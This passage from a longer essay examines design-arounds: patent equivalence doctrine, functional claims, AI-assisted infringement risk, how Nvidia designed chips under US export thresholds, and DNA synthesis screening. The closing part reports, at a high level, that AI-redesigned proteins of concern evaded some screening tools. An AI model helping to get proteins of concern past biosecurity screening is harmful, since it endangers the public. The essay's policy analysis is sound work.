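Lim calls this a revival. The law professors Allison and Lemley had pronounced the doctrine dead after studying decisions between 1999 and 2005. The 24% success rate they found for patent holders looks no worse than Lim's, but in more than two-thirds of those successes the patent holder had only defeated a request to end the case before trial. Patent holders actually won on equivalents in under 10% of cases, and against that lower figure Lim reports a doubling. That seems plausible, although it depends on the two teams having classified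 messy decisions in the same way.

Patent holders won about one in four cases against direct competitors and one in eight against other defendants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These percentages suggest that a defendant whose product falls outside the literal words of a claim usually wins if the case reaches a decision. They don't give the odds that a typical design-around will survive, because most patent cases settle and legal databases miss many jury verdicts. A company sued over something like the nylon ring would presumably settle, leaving the courts to decide the less clear-cut cases.

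Some patent holders also lose because they argue badly. The two lawyers who wrote the Bloomberg Government article have represented patent holders who rely on the doctrine, so they have some interest in its reputation, but their examples are specific. In one case a court dismissed part of an expert's evidence as "because I said so" testimony and another as a "word salad". Well-prepared patent holders can still succeed. The law firm Finnegan describes an appeal in which the Federal Circuit revived an equivalents theory that the chip-patent company VLSI had brought against Intel.

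### Britain and the Unified Patent Court

Britain adopted a broader doctrine in *Actavis v. Eli Lilly* (2017). Lilly's patent claimed the use of a cancer drug, pemetrexed disodium, together with vitamin B12. Actavis planned to sell pemetrexed in other chemical forms, such as a different salt. The UK Supreme Court held that this would infringe.

British judges now ask whether the variant achieves substantially the same result in substantially the same way as the invention. If it does, they ask two more questions, which Carpmaels & Ransford's *The Doctrine of Equivalents* sets out. The first is whether a skilled reader who knew that the variant worked would find it obvious that it worked in substantially the same way. The second is whether that reader would have concluded that the patent holder still meant to insist on the literal words. The variant infringes only if the answer to the first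 is yes and the answer to the second is no.

The wording matters for automated search because the imaginary reader already knows that the variant works. Suppose a program tests thousands of salts and finds one that works, though no chemist would have predicted it. That unpredictability doesn't protect the company that sells it if a chemist, told that it works, would see at once that the drug was working in the same way as before.

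British courts also pay much less attention to what happened at the patent office. Lilly had narrowed its claim to the disodium salt after an examiner objected, but the court still found that Actavis infringed. Lilly won a similar US dispute over the same drug in 2019, but it had to persuade the Federal Circuit that the reason for its amendment had little to do with the choice of salt.

Patent holders quickly took up the new doctrine. Equivalents came up in a growing share of UK infringement judgments after 2018, peaking at 90% in 2020, according to Carpmaels & Ransford. That figure counts judgments in which litigants made the argument, whether or not it succeeded.

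The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and serves a group of EU countries, had to develop its own approach to equivalence. Its Hague division set out a test in *Plant-e v. Arkyne* (November 2024), a case about generating electricity from living plants. The judges considered whether the variant solved essentially the same problem and performed essentially the same function, whether wider protection would be fair to the patent holder, and whether competitors could still be reasonably certain of their position. They also allowed a defence for a product that was itself not new or inventive compared with earlier technology. They found infringement by equivalence, but their first-instance ruling did not bind the court's other divisions.

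### Claims written by function

The stool's inventor might try to avoid this trouble with a functional claim, such as "a seat, three legs, and means for keeping the legs from spreading". Read broadly, it would cover the metal ring, the nylon ring, the deep sockets and any other solution anyone ever thinks of.

In *Halliburton v. Walker* (1946), the US Supreme Court invalidated patent claims that described the new part of a device only by what it did. Walker had improved a device that measured the depth of fluid in oil wells by timing echoes. The new part was tuned to pick out echoes from the joints in the pipe. Walker used a tuned tube for this, and Halliburton used an electric filter. The Court worried that such wording would frighten other inventors away from looking for better devices, since Walker's claims would cover any they found.

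Congress reversed part of that decision in 1952. Under what is now section 112(f), an inventor may claim a "means" for performing a function, but the claim covers only the structures in the patent's description that perform it, plus their equivalents. If the stool patent describes a metal ring, "means for keeping the legs from spreading" covers that ring and close substitutes, but almost certainly not the sockets.

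Patent lawyers then designed around section 112(f) itself. Courts had strongly presumed that it didn't apply to a claim without the word "means", so drafters wrote "module" or "mechanism" instead. In *Williamson v. Citrix* (2015), the full Federal Circuit abandoned the strong presumption. Judges now consider whether skilled readers would understand the chosen words as the name of a structure. The claim in *Williamson* included a "distributed learning control module" for online classes. The court found that "module" was a substitute for "means", and it held the affected claims invalid because the description gave no procedure by which software could do the job. The court had relied on the presence of a single word, and after drafters learned to avoid that word, it adopted a test of how the wording functions.

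A functional claim can also fail because it covers more than the inventor has taught. *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on the protein and blocks it. The patents identified 26 such antibodies by their amino acid sequences, but the claims potentially covered millions. To find the rest, scientists could either generate many antibodies and test which ones worked, or take one that worked, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones and test the results.

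The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid. A patent must enable skilled readers to make and use everything it claims, perhaps with a reasonable amount of experimentation, but Amgen had in effect described a trial-and-error search and claimed everything it might find. Borrowing an analogy from a brief, the Court compared this to finding 26 combinations that open a complicated lock, then claiming every combination that would open it and telling readers to try settings at random.

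This reluctance goes back at least to *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854), in which the Court refused to let Samuel Morse claim every use of electromagnetism to print signs at a distance. The claim would have covered any simpler or cheaper telegraph invented later, even though Morse had not taught anyone how to build it. Inventors receive exclusive rights in exchange for what they disclose. If those rights covered the result itself, the first person to achieve it by a poor method could charge everyone who later found a better one.

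Law360's *4 Patent Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* lists the standards for invalidating antibody patents among the issues before the courts.

### What AI tools are doing

Inventors already use AI to produce variants of their own inventions. In Wong's interview *AI-Driven Design and IP Laws* (2026), the patent lawyer Grant Steyer describes clients who ask for alternative versions, or for several solutions to a problem, such as how to turn a sample carried through a machine by compressed air. Some of the output is useless. One draft application described something physically impossible, which the inventor had left in because "ChatGPT was convincing". A competitor could make the same kind of request about someone else's claim, but Steyer's examples come from inventors, so they are only indirect evidence about design-arounds.

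Henry Perritt, a law professor, had ChatGPT draft a patent application for software that would search for products infringing a patent, then told it to add an analysis under the doctrine of equivalents (Perritt 2025, *Patenting an AI-Generated Infringement Detector*). He made minor corrections and filed the result. The examiner did not object to the use of AI but finally rejected the application because the subject matter was ineligible for a patent and the invention was obvious. The experiment shows that a language model can produce an equivalents analysis on request, but it involved only one application, and no court tested the analysis.

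Several practitioners are more worried that AI will lead its users into infringement. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions, Infringe this Patent*, Richardson, who runs a patent advisory firm, argues that many companies used to avoid strong patents by accident because they never had time to build the better version of their product. Richardson recalls a client whose engineers had posted a video explaining how they implemented a patented capability, though they had never got around to building it. Coding tools now make it easy to build the better version, which may contain every element of somebody's claim. Richardson's evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism makes sense.

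Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026), by an in-house lawyer at Thermo Fisher Scientific, uses a hypothetical example to show how this could happen in a laboratory. An employee asks a chatbot for a method and puts it in a product manual. The chatbot's answer lacks the author names in a journal article and the numbered claims in a patent, either of which might have prompted someone to call a lawyer. Under well-established law, ignorance of the patent is no defence to direct infringement, and once the patent holder sends a notice, the company may also become liable for infringement by customers who follow the manual.

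Software vendors say they can reduce the risk. Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, has said that the company discards a generated design if it looks like something in the training data. Steyer calls this "a good first step", but the check compares appearance, and a patent claim covers any design that has all the required elements. A stool with an oval seat and curved legs may look nothing like the drawing in a patent and still have the wooden seat, three legs and metal ring that the claim requires.

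None of these accounts measures how often an AI tool finds a design-around that works, sells and survives in court. Surviving in court is likely to be the difficult part. A program can check a design against the literal claim fairly easily by going through its elements, but nobody has an equally easy check for equivalence. Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, called equivalence the least predictable doctrine in patent law to apply, as Lim (2020) notes in *Judging Equivalents*. A careful company will therefore want a design that differs from the claim by more than the literal wording requires, and will still have to check it against everyone else's patents.

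### Whether cheap design-arounds weaken patents

A patent is worth less if rivals can easily avoid it. Suppose each element of a claim has a 10% chance of having a working substitute that rivals can find and that no court would treat as equivalent. Rivals need to replace only one element, so if the chances are independent, they can avoid a claim with *n* elements with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three elements and 65% for ten. If better software raised the chance for each element to 30%, those figures would rise to 66% and 97%. The numbers are only illustrative, because the parts of a real machine depend on one another. But inventors who expected such odds might spend less on research, or keep their inventions secret where they could.

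Patent law encourages designing around, for the reasons given earlier. That is a convincing defence of the socketed stool, but a less convincing one of design-arounds that take almost no effort to find. An inventor recovers the cost of research during the time rivals take to catch up, and part of that time has always come from the effort of finding an alternative. If that effort disappears, the inventor may not recover the cost, even if each redesign is legitimate.

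Another reply is that inventors can use the same tools. Before filing, the stool's inventor could ask them for every way to keep three legs from spreading, then claim "a ring of any material" and write a separate claim for the sockets. A rival would have to avoid both claims. This should work well for close variants. For more distant ones, each additional claim must cover something new and not obvious, and after *Amgen* the inventor must also teach readers how to make it. A long list of machine-made variants can also hurt the inventor, since any variant the inventor describes but doesn't claim goes to the public.

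Two other rules limit the tactic. US patent office guidance from November 2025 treats AI as a tool and still requires a human to have conceived the invention, so an inventor may have no right to a variant that came entirely from a program. As software makes substitutes easier to list, it also becomes harder to argue under *Festo* that a substitute was unforeseeable. The Federal Circuit later held in the same case, *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co., Ltd* (2007), that a substitute can be foreseeable even if the applicant didn't know it would satisfy the test for equivalence.

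Timing also favours the rival. The inventor has to think of variants before filing, while rivals can search for years afterwards, with newer tools and a published claim that mostly stays the same. The doctrine of equivalents partly offsets this because it can cover substitutes that use later technology, but only if they work in much the same way.

Automated search for design-arounds will probably affect some patents much more than others. Those at greatest risk cover one of many workable arrangements, like the ring on the stool or the charging circuit in the vacuum cleaner. A patent on a drug molecule is much harder to design around, because an ordinary generic must contain the same active ingredient. A patent on the drug's formulation is easier, as Actelion found when its rival chose a different pH.

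## Chip export thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sets export thresholds for chips, mainly to keep China from getting chips that can train and run advanced AI systems with military uses. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in question. If a threshold is 4,800, a chip that scores 4,799 falls outside it, even if it is nearly identical to one that scores 4,800. The thresholds have no counterpart to patent law's doctrine of equivalents, under which a product can infringe a claim without meeting its literal terms.

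### The October 2022 test

The first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to a chip only if it met two conditions. One was computing power. The chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Chips can usually do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale.

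The other condition was an *interconnect bandwidth* of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly share intermediate results.

The drafters anticipated some workarounds. A chip met the transfer-rate threshold if it was "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a maker couldn't evade the rule by putting a removable software limiter on a fast chip. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest product of bit length and speed counted. The bureau took the speeds from the maker's manual or brochure.

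The rule covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia's A100 met them, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a link speed of 400, so the rule didn't cover it. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 and calling the result the H800.

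The change slowed only the links among chips in the same server, usually eight of them. Moving a given amount of data between two of these chips took 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, and 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100. Nvidia did not change the separate, slower network that connects servers. Engineers can also arrange the work so that a chip keeps calculating while data is in transit. A buyer willing to rewrite some software could therefore still get most of an H100's performance from an H800.

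### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the bureau dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test and added a density threshold, the National Law Review reports. The bureau explained that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

The measure of computing power stayed almost the same but got a new name, *total processing performance* (TPP):

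TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. MacTOPS is how many trillion of these a chip could do each second at its theoretical peak. The TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chipmakers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP equals the advertised TOPS times the bit length, as in 2022.

*Performance density* takes account of the chip's size:

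performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only areas made with modern, three-dimensional transistors count. The density test addresses a weakness of any limit on single chips, which is that a maker can split a design into smaller chips for a buyer to reconnect. For example, a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 10. If its maker split it into four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, every chip would be well under 4,800 but would still have a density of 10.

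The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used the two measures together to define an upper and a lower band. Data-centre chips in the upper band needed a licence for export to China, which the bureau would normally refuse. A new exception could let exporters ship those in the lower band after notifying the bureau.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
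|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 were both in the upper band, since their computing power had never changed. Nvidia's answer was the H20.

Nvidia lists the server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main TPP limit. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result, because the chip does half as many operations at twice the bit length. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

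The H20 uses the same size of die with most of its computing capacity switched off. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The TPP is too low for the first and third rows of the table, and the density is too low for the second and fourth. Its TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below the lower band, so it didn't even require a notification. Nvidia's engineers evidently chose a design just inside the binding limit, as an optimizer would.

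Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, which put it in the upper band. Nvidia then released a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, below that band.

Neither band measured *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 had:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
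|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The link speed also went back up to 900. Once the bureau had stopped measuring it, Nvidia had no reason to keep it low.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

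A language model answers a question in two stages. In *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each number it fetches from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so the limit is usually how fast it calculates. In *decoding*, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. It has to fetch the whole model again for each new token and does little calculation with it, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth.

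Suppose a model consists of 70 billion numbers of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes about two operations per number per token, or 280 trillion in total. At peak speed, an H100 would need 0.14 seconds for this, and an H20, which has 15% of the H100's computing power, would need 0.95 seconds. To write the answer for a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. The H100 can do that at most 48 times a second and the H20 57 times. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster at writing the answer, even though it is nearly seven times slower at processing the prompt.

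That advantage holds only while few people use the chip. A chip that serves many users together can read each number once and use it for all of them, which makes calculation the bottleneck again. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. This estimate leaves out the memory that each user's conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20. Still, models that reason at length before answering spend most of their time decoding, and they became common soon after the bureau wrote the 2023 rule. TPP was a fairly good proxy for a chip's usefulness in training models but a poor one for its usefulness in running them, which was a growing use.

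In December 2024 the bureau introduced a rule controlling high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that give processors like the H20 their speed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change. The rule covered memory sold separately, but not an H20 with the same kind of memory already attached.

### A search over compliant designs

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton researchers Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) tried to estimate how much better a chip could get without crossing the limits. They identified the chip features that the rules restrict, then ran a design space exploration. In this kind of search, a program goes through many combinations of features, such as the number of processing cores and the size of the on-chip memory, and estimates how each would perform. They considered only designs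 that complied with the rules and scored them on language-model work.

The best designs improved prefill by 4% and decoding by 27% over "a restricted device baseline". If that baseline is a chip that the rules keep out of China, as the wording suggests, a compliant chip could outperform a forbidden one at both stages. The larger gain in decoding is to be expected, because the rules cap computing power, which prefill depends on, but leave designers much freer with memory, which decoding depends on.

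These estimates are for chips that nobody has built. They cover running a model, so they are weak evidence about training one, and a chip that is 27% better in simulation may be too expensive to manufacture. The exercise does show that chip rules are as open to automated design-arounds as the kettle limit was, with a simulator replacing the formula for boiling time.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have needed automated search to design around the thresholds. The A800 was an existing chip with slower links, and the H20 was made from a die the company already knew how to make. Manufacturing causes most of the delay in a chip design-around. A better search program would probably shift designs somewhat towards chips built from scratch around the limits, more than it would make them arrive sooner.

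To improve the rules, Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators look at how features of a chip affect the work it does and set limits on those features alongside TPP. Regulators could use this approach to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. The US rules do that partly by how the maker designed or marketed a chip, but a maker can quickly change its marketing. The researchers suggest specifying gaming chips whose structure makes them poor at AI.

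Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict real performance. If a measure predicted it perfectly, all chips with the same score would be equally fast, but chips with the same TPP can differ a great deal. They found that combining existing measures with architectural limits made the performance distributions up to 42.4 times narrower than using theoretical computing power alone. For example, if the chips in one group generated between 40 and 140 tokens a second, a 42.4-fold reduction would shrink that range from 100 tokens a second to between two and three.

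"Up to" means that this was the best case. The chips in the comparison also had not yet been designed to defeat the new measure. Memory bandwidth tracked computing power fairly reliably until the 2023 rule gave Nvidia a reason to separate them. An architectural limit would probably be harder to design around than TPP because it is more closely related to what the chip does, but it would first need to be tested with the same kind of search.

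### The H20 and H200 decisions

The bureau had a faster tool than rewriting the thresholds. Under the 2022 rule, it can tell an individual company that a shipment needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. It can give this notice orally if a written notice follows within two working days.

The government appears to have used this power on the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it to get a licence before selling the chip to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials had finally restricted the features that made the H20 useful, and they did it by naming the chip. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

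That figure shows why lawmakers like published numbers. Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet a published limit, and a private notice then made that limit useless as a guide. An export official might reply that the uncertainty is intended, because a firm that fears such a notice will stay further below the limit.

The US government then reversed the policy. In July 2025 officials told Nvidia that they would grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

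The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence for export to China and Macau, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the bureau seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

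The drafters carefully defined memory bandwidth when it became a published limit, because a chipmaker might try to lower the figure by moving some memory off the chip's package or reaching it through another connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires all bandwidth to memory chips to be counted, wherever those chips are, unless it already counts as interconnect bandwidth.

Several other conditions make it hard to design a chip for this rule:

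- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, which excludes anything designed later to fit the limits.
- Total computing power shipped to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers in the same product. For a chip made only for China, like the H20, half of the American total is zero.
- The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
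- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. In 2022 the brochure was enough.

The first two are the cleverest, since they tie the permitted chip to one that a maker has another reason to sell. One odd result is that the hardest rule to design around lets through the most powerful chips, with 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) links to a report that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. Approved chips may not have been delivered, but at that scale the number of chips may matter more than their specifications.

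### Rules about users and factories

Other controls depend on who gets a chip and what they do with it. The 2022 rule already required a licence for a wide range of items if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. Even this end-use rule needed a structural definition. A "supercomputer" is a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high.

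The 2023 revision added a test of the buyer's nationality. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad to train their models. In May 2026 it repeated in guidance that this requirement still applied, although it had stopped enforcing some others (listed in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

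Company structures can be redesigned as easily as chips, and often more cheaply. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on named firms to their affiliates, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Within weeks it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Chips can also be checked at the factory. Nvidia and most of its competitors design chips but pay a *foundry*, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A foundry receives a layout and may not know what the finished product is for. In 2024 it emerged that chips TSMC had made for another customer were in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. The thresholds covered these chips, but TSMC didn't know they were for Huawei.

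In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a *rebuttable presumption*, which treats a measurable feature as proof of something until the regulated party shows otherwise. The Bureau presumes that an advanced logic chip made by a foundry is in the upper band and meant for data centres. The foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption if, for example, the chip's designer is on an approved list. The original rule also allowed this if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

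The transistor count is also a proxy, but it is more reliable than a brochure because the factory makes the transistors itself. The presumption also shifts the burden of proof. A doubtful chip can't ship until someone shows that it is within the limit, whereas an ordinary threshold lets it ship unless an official shows that it exceeds the limit.

### Renting computing power abroad

None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting the chips abroad. If a Malaysian firm bought H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, the export was lawful, and a customer in Beijing could train a model on them over the internet. This is a design-around of the transaction rather than the chip, since the customer gets the same computing power from the same chips, under an arrangement that the word "export" doesn't cover.

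The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

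"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to exceed the threshold. That was a small installation by late 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024.

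The main dates are as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The bureau files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | Publication; the rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | End of the 90 days in which data centres already serving these customers must get a licence |

An operator could try to stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work over several sites. The rule therefore counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site displays. That exemption is a functional test, so someone will have to check what the chips are doing.

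Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. Some will presumably end up with capacity just below 12,000,000, as the H20 ended up just below 2,400. That need not defeat the rule, because several unconnected clusters of 700 chips are much worse for training a large model than one big cluster. A customer who avoids the limit this way therefore loses much of what the rule is meant to deny. Splitting up the chips is less of a handicap for running a finished model, which many small installations can do independently.

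The unit also doesn't account for memory bandwidth. An H200 counts as much as an H100 towards the 12,000,000 allowance, though it has 43% more bandwidth. An operator who wants to run models will therefore get more out of the allowance with H200s.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. There is an exception for American-owned buyers who meet reporting conditions. The rule also narrows the ways that designers in countries facing a licence requirement can overcome the foundry presumption.

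### Failure or real cost

Critics say the thresholds failed because each one led to a legal chip that could do much of what the banned chip could. This criticism is largely right about the 2022 test. The H800 kept all of the H100's computing power for AI, and the bureau concluded that chips below the threshold were still useful for training. Interconnect bandwidth was a poor feature to rely on because Nvidia could lower it without ruining the chip.

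Even so, the lower bandwidth was a nuisance. DeepSeek's engineers described setting aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication between chips. Every large training run needs some of this work, so faster links would not have freed all 20 units, and 15% is probably an upper limit on the share lost to this workaround. A company with less able engineers might have lost more.

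The 2023 thresholds worked better, at least for training. To match the peak computing power of one H100, a buyer needs 6.7 H20s, which use nearly four times the electricity at their rated power and 6.7 times the silicon. That is a serious expense for a project that needs thousands of chips. For decoding, the thresholds add little or no expense. Whether they failed depends on which use the government most wanted to prevent, and its stated reason in 2023 was training.

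Regulators were also slow to respond to redesigned chips. The A800 was on sale for about a year before the October 2023 rule covered it. That December, Commerce Secretary Raimondo warned that she would control the next such chip within a day, but the H20 was then on sale for more than a year. Chinese companies could stock up in the meantime.

Chinese AI still trails American AI. A group of US senators cited estimates of six to nine months in a letter of 12 November 2026, EconoTimes reports. Supporters of the controls can point to this gap, but it is weak evidence for or against them because it also reflects money, talent and China's own chip industry, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the thresholds.

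Smuggling also makes it harder to judge how well the thresholds work. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, over possible diversion, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. If someone did send those chips to China unlawfully, that was cheating, not a design-around, and no change in the thresholds would have stopped it. Smuggled H100s make the thresholds look less effective than they are, because they let Chinese laboratories avoid the handicap that the H20 was supposed to impose. Smuggling also suggests that the handicap is real, since buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers for an H100 if the legal chip were just as good.

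## DNA synthesis screening: lists, similarity and predicted function

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the DNA by post. DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for building a protein. Drug companies, universities and contract laboratories buy most synthetic DNA. But a supplier could unknowingly make a gene that helps a pathogen cause disease, so many suppliers screen their orders.

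Like the chip thresholds, screening is meant to keep a capability from certain people, so an unlisted protein that does the same harm as a listed one is just as bad. Unlike the chip rules, screening uses a list and a similarity test instead of a number, and has a person review each match before anyone decides what to do about it.

### What suppliers check

A *sequence of concern* is a DNA or RNA sequence that screening rules require suppliers to flag. To find one, software compares each order with a large database of known sequences. Under the US framework of 2024, an order counted as a sequence of concern if its "best match" in the database belonged to a pathogen or toxin that the government regulates.

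When the software flags an order, an expert examines the match and the supplier checks the customer. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the US guidance for this stage. The supplier should collect the customer's name, institution and proposed use, look at evidence such as publications or permits, and compare the name with the government's list of restricted parties. If doubts remain, the supplier should decline the order and report it. A flagged order can still end in a sale, since a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a listed pathogen.

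Because an expert reviews flagged orders, over-inclusion is less serious here than in a tax or a patent. A customer with a harmless order waits a few extra days, and the supplier pays for the expert's time. The delay and expense still matter to suppliers, who compete on price and speed with firms that may screen less.

### Listing organisms instead of genes

Suppose a city bans restaurants from using any recipe in ten old cookbooks, because each book contains a few poisonous dishes. The ban also covers hundreds of recipes for bread and soup, and it misses every poisonous dish in other books. If the city exempted recipes that also appear in unlisted cookbooks, restaurants could make the plain bread again, but not a harmless soup that appears in only one of the ten.

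A definition by source organism has the same two faults. Most of a pathogen's genes have ordinary functions, such as copying DNA or breaking down sugar, and would be harmless on their own. An unlisted organism, on the other hand, may have a gene that does serious damage.

The 2024 US framework's definition of a "sequence of concern" excluded any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism or toxin. According to guidance for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the framework also allowed suppliers to identify "exempted sequences", which meet the definition but pose no known risk of disease or poisoning.

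Under-inclusion is harder to fix, because someone has to decide which unlisted genes are dangerous. US health officials took a first step in 2023 with guidance recommending that suppliers also flag sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", whatever organism they come from. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* (Godbold and Scholz, 2024) describes this guidance as a shift away from classifying sequences by organism alone. The 2024 framework would have included such sequences in its definition from 13 October 2026.

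The phrase "contribute to pathogenicity" is less precise than it looks. Godbold and Scholz point out that researchers have often applied the label "virulence factor" to any gene a pathogen needs to stay alive inside its host, including genes for ordinary metabolism and structure. A pathogen can need a gene to survive without using it to cause disease.

The industry's own protocol is even broader, defining a sequence of concern as, ideally, any sequence that someone could misuse to cause significant harm. That is close to what everyone wants to control, but it gives a supplier very little help in judging a particular order. Seltzer and colleagues complain that the official definitions are also vague and that suppliers have to interpret them on their own. Suppliers may lose customers if they read the definitions too strictly, or break the rules if they read them too loosely.

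Regulators had a good reason to start with organisms. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) found that an accurate oversight system could not rest on predictions of what a sequence would do. ("Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins that US law regulates most closely.) The report described classification by sequence as feasible and as a way to make the regulations clearer, and it suggested a milder "yellow flag" for other sequences that deserved attention.

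In effect, the committee gave up some accuracy for certainty. Whether that is still a good trade depends on how easily people can design new proteins and how well software can predict what a protein does, both of which have changed since 2010.

### Redesigned proteins

A similarity test relies on proteins with the same function having related sequences, which they usually do because they descend from a common ancestor. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI design tools can already produce working proteins whose sequences differ substantially from natural ones. Sequence is therefore becoming a worse proxy for function, just as computing power became a worse proxy for a chip's usefulness.

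In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that some screening tools did not reliably flag AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Software patches raised average detection to 97% of the variants that a computer model scored as most likely to work, but nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked.

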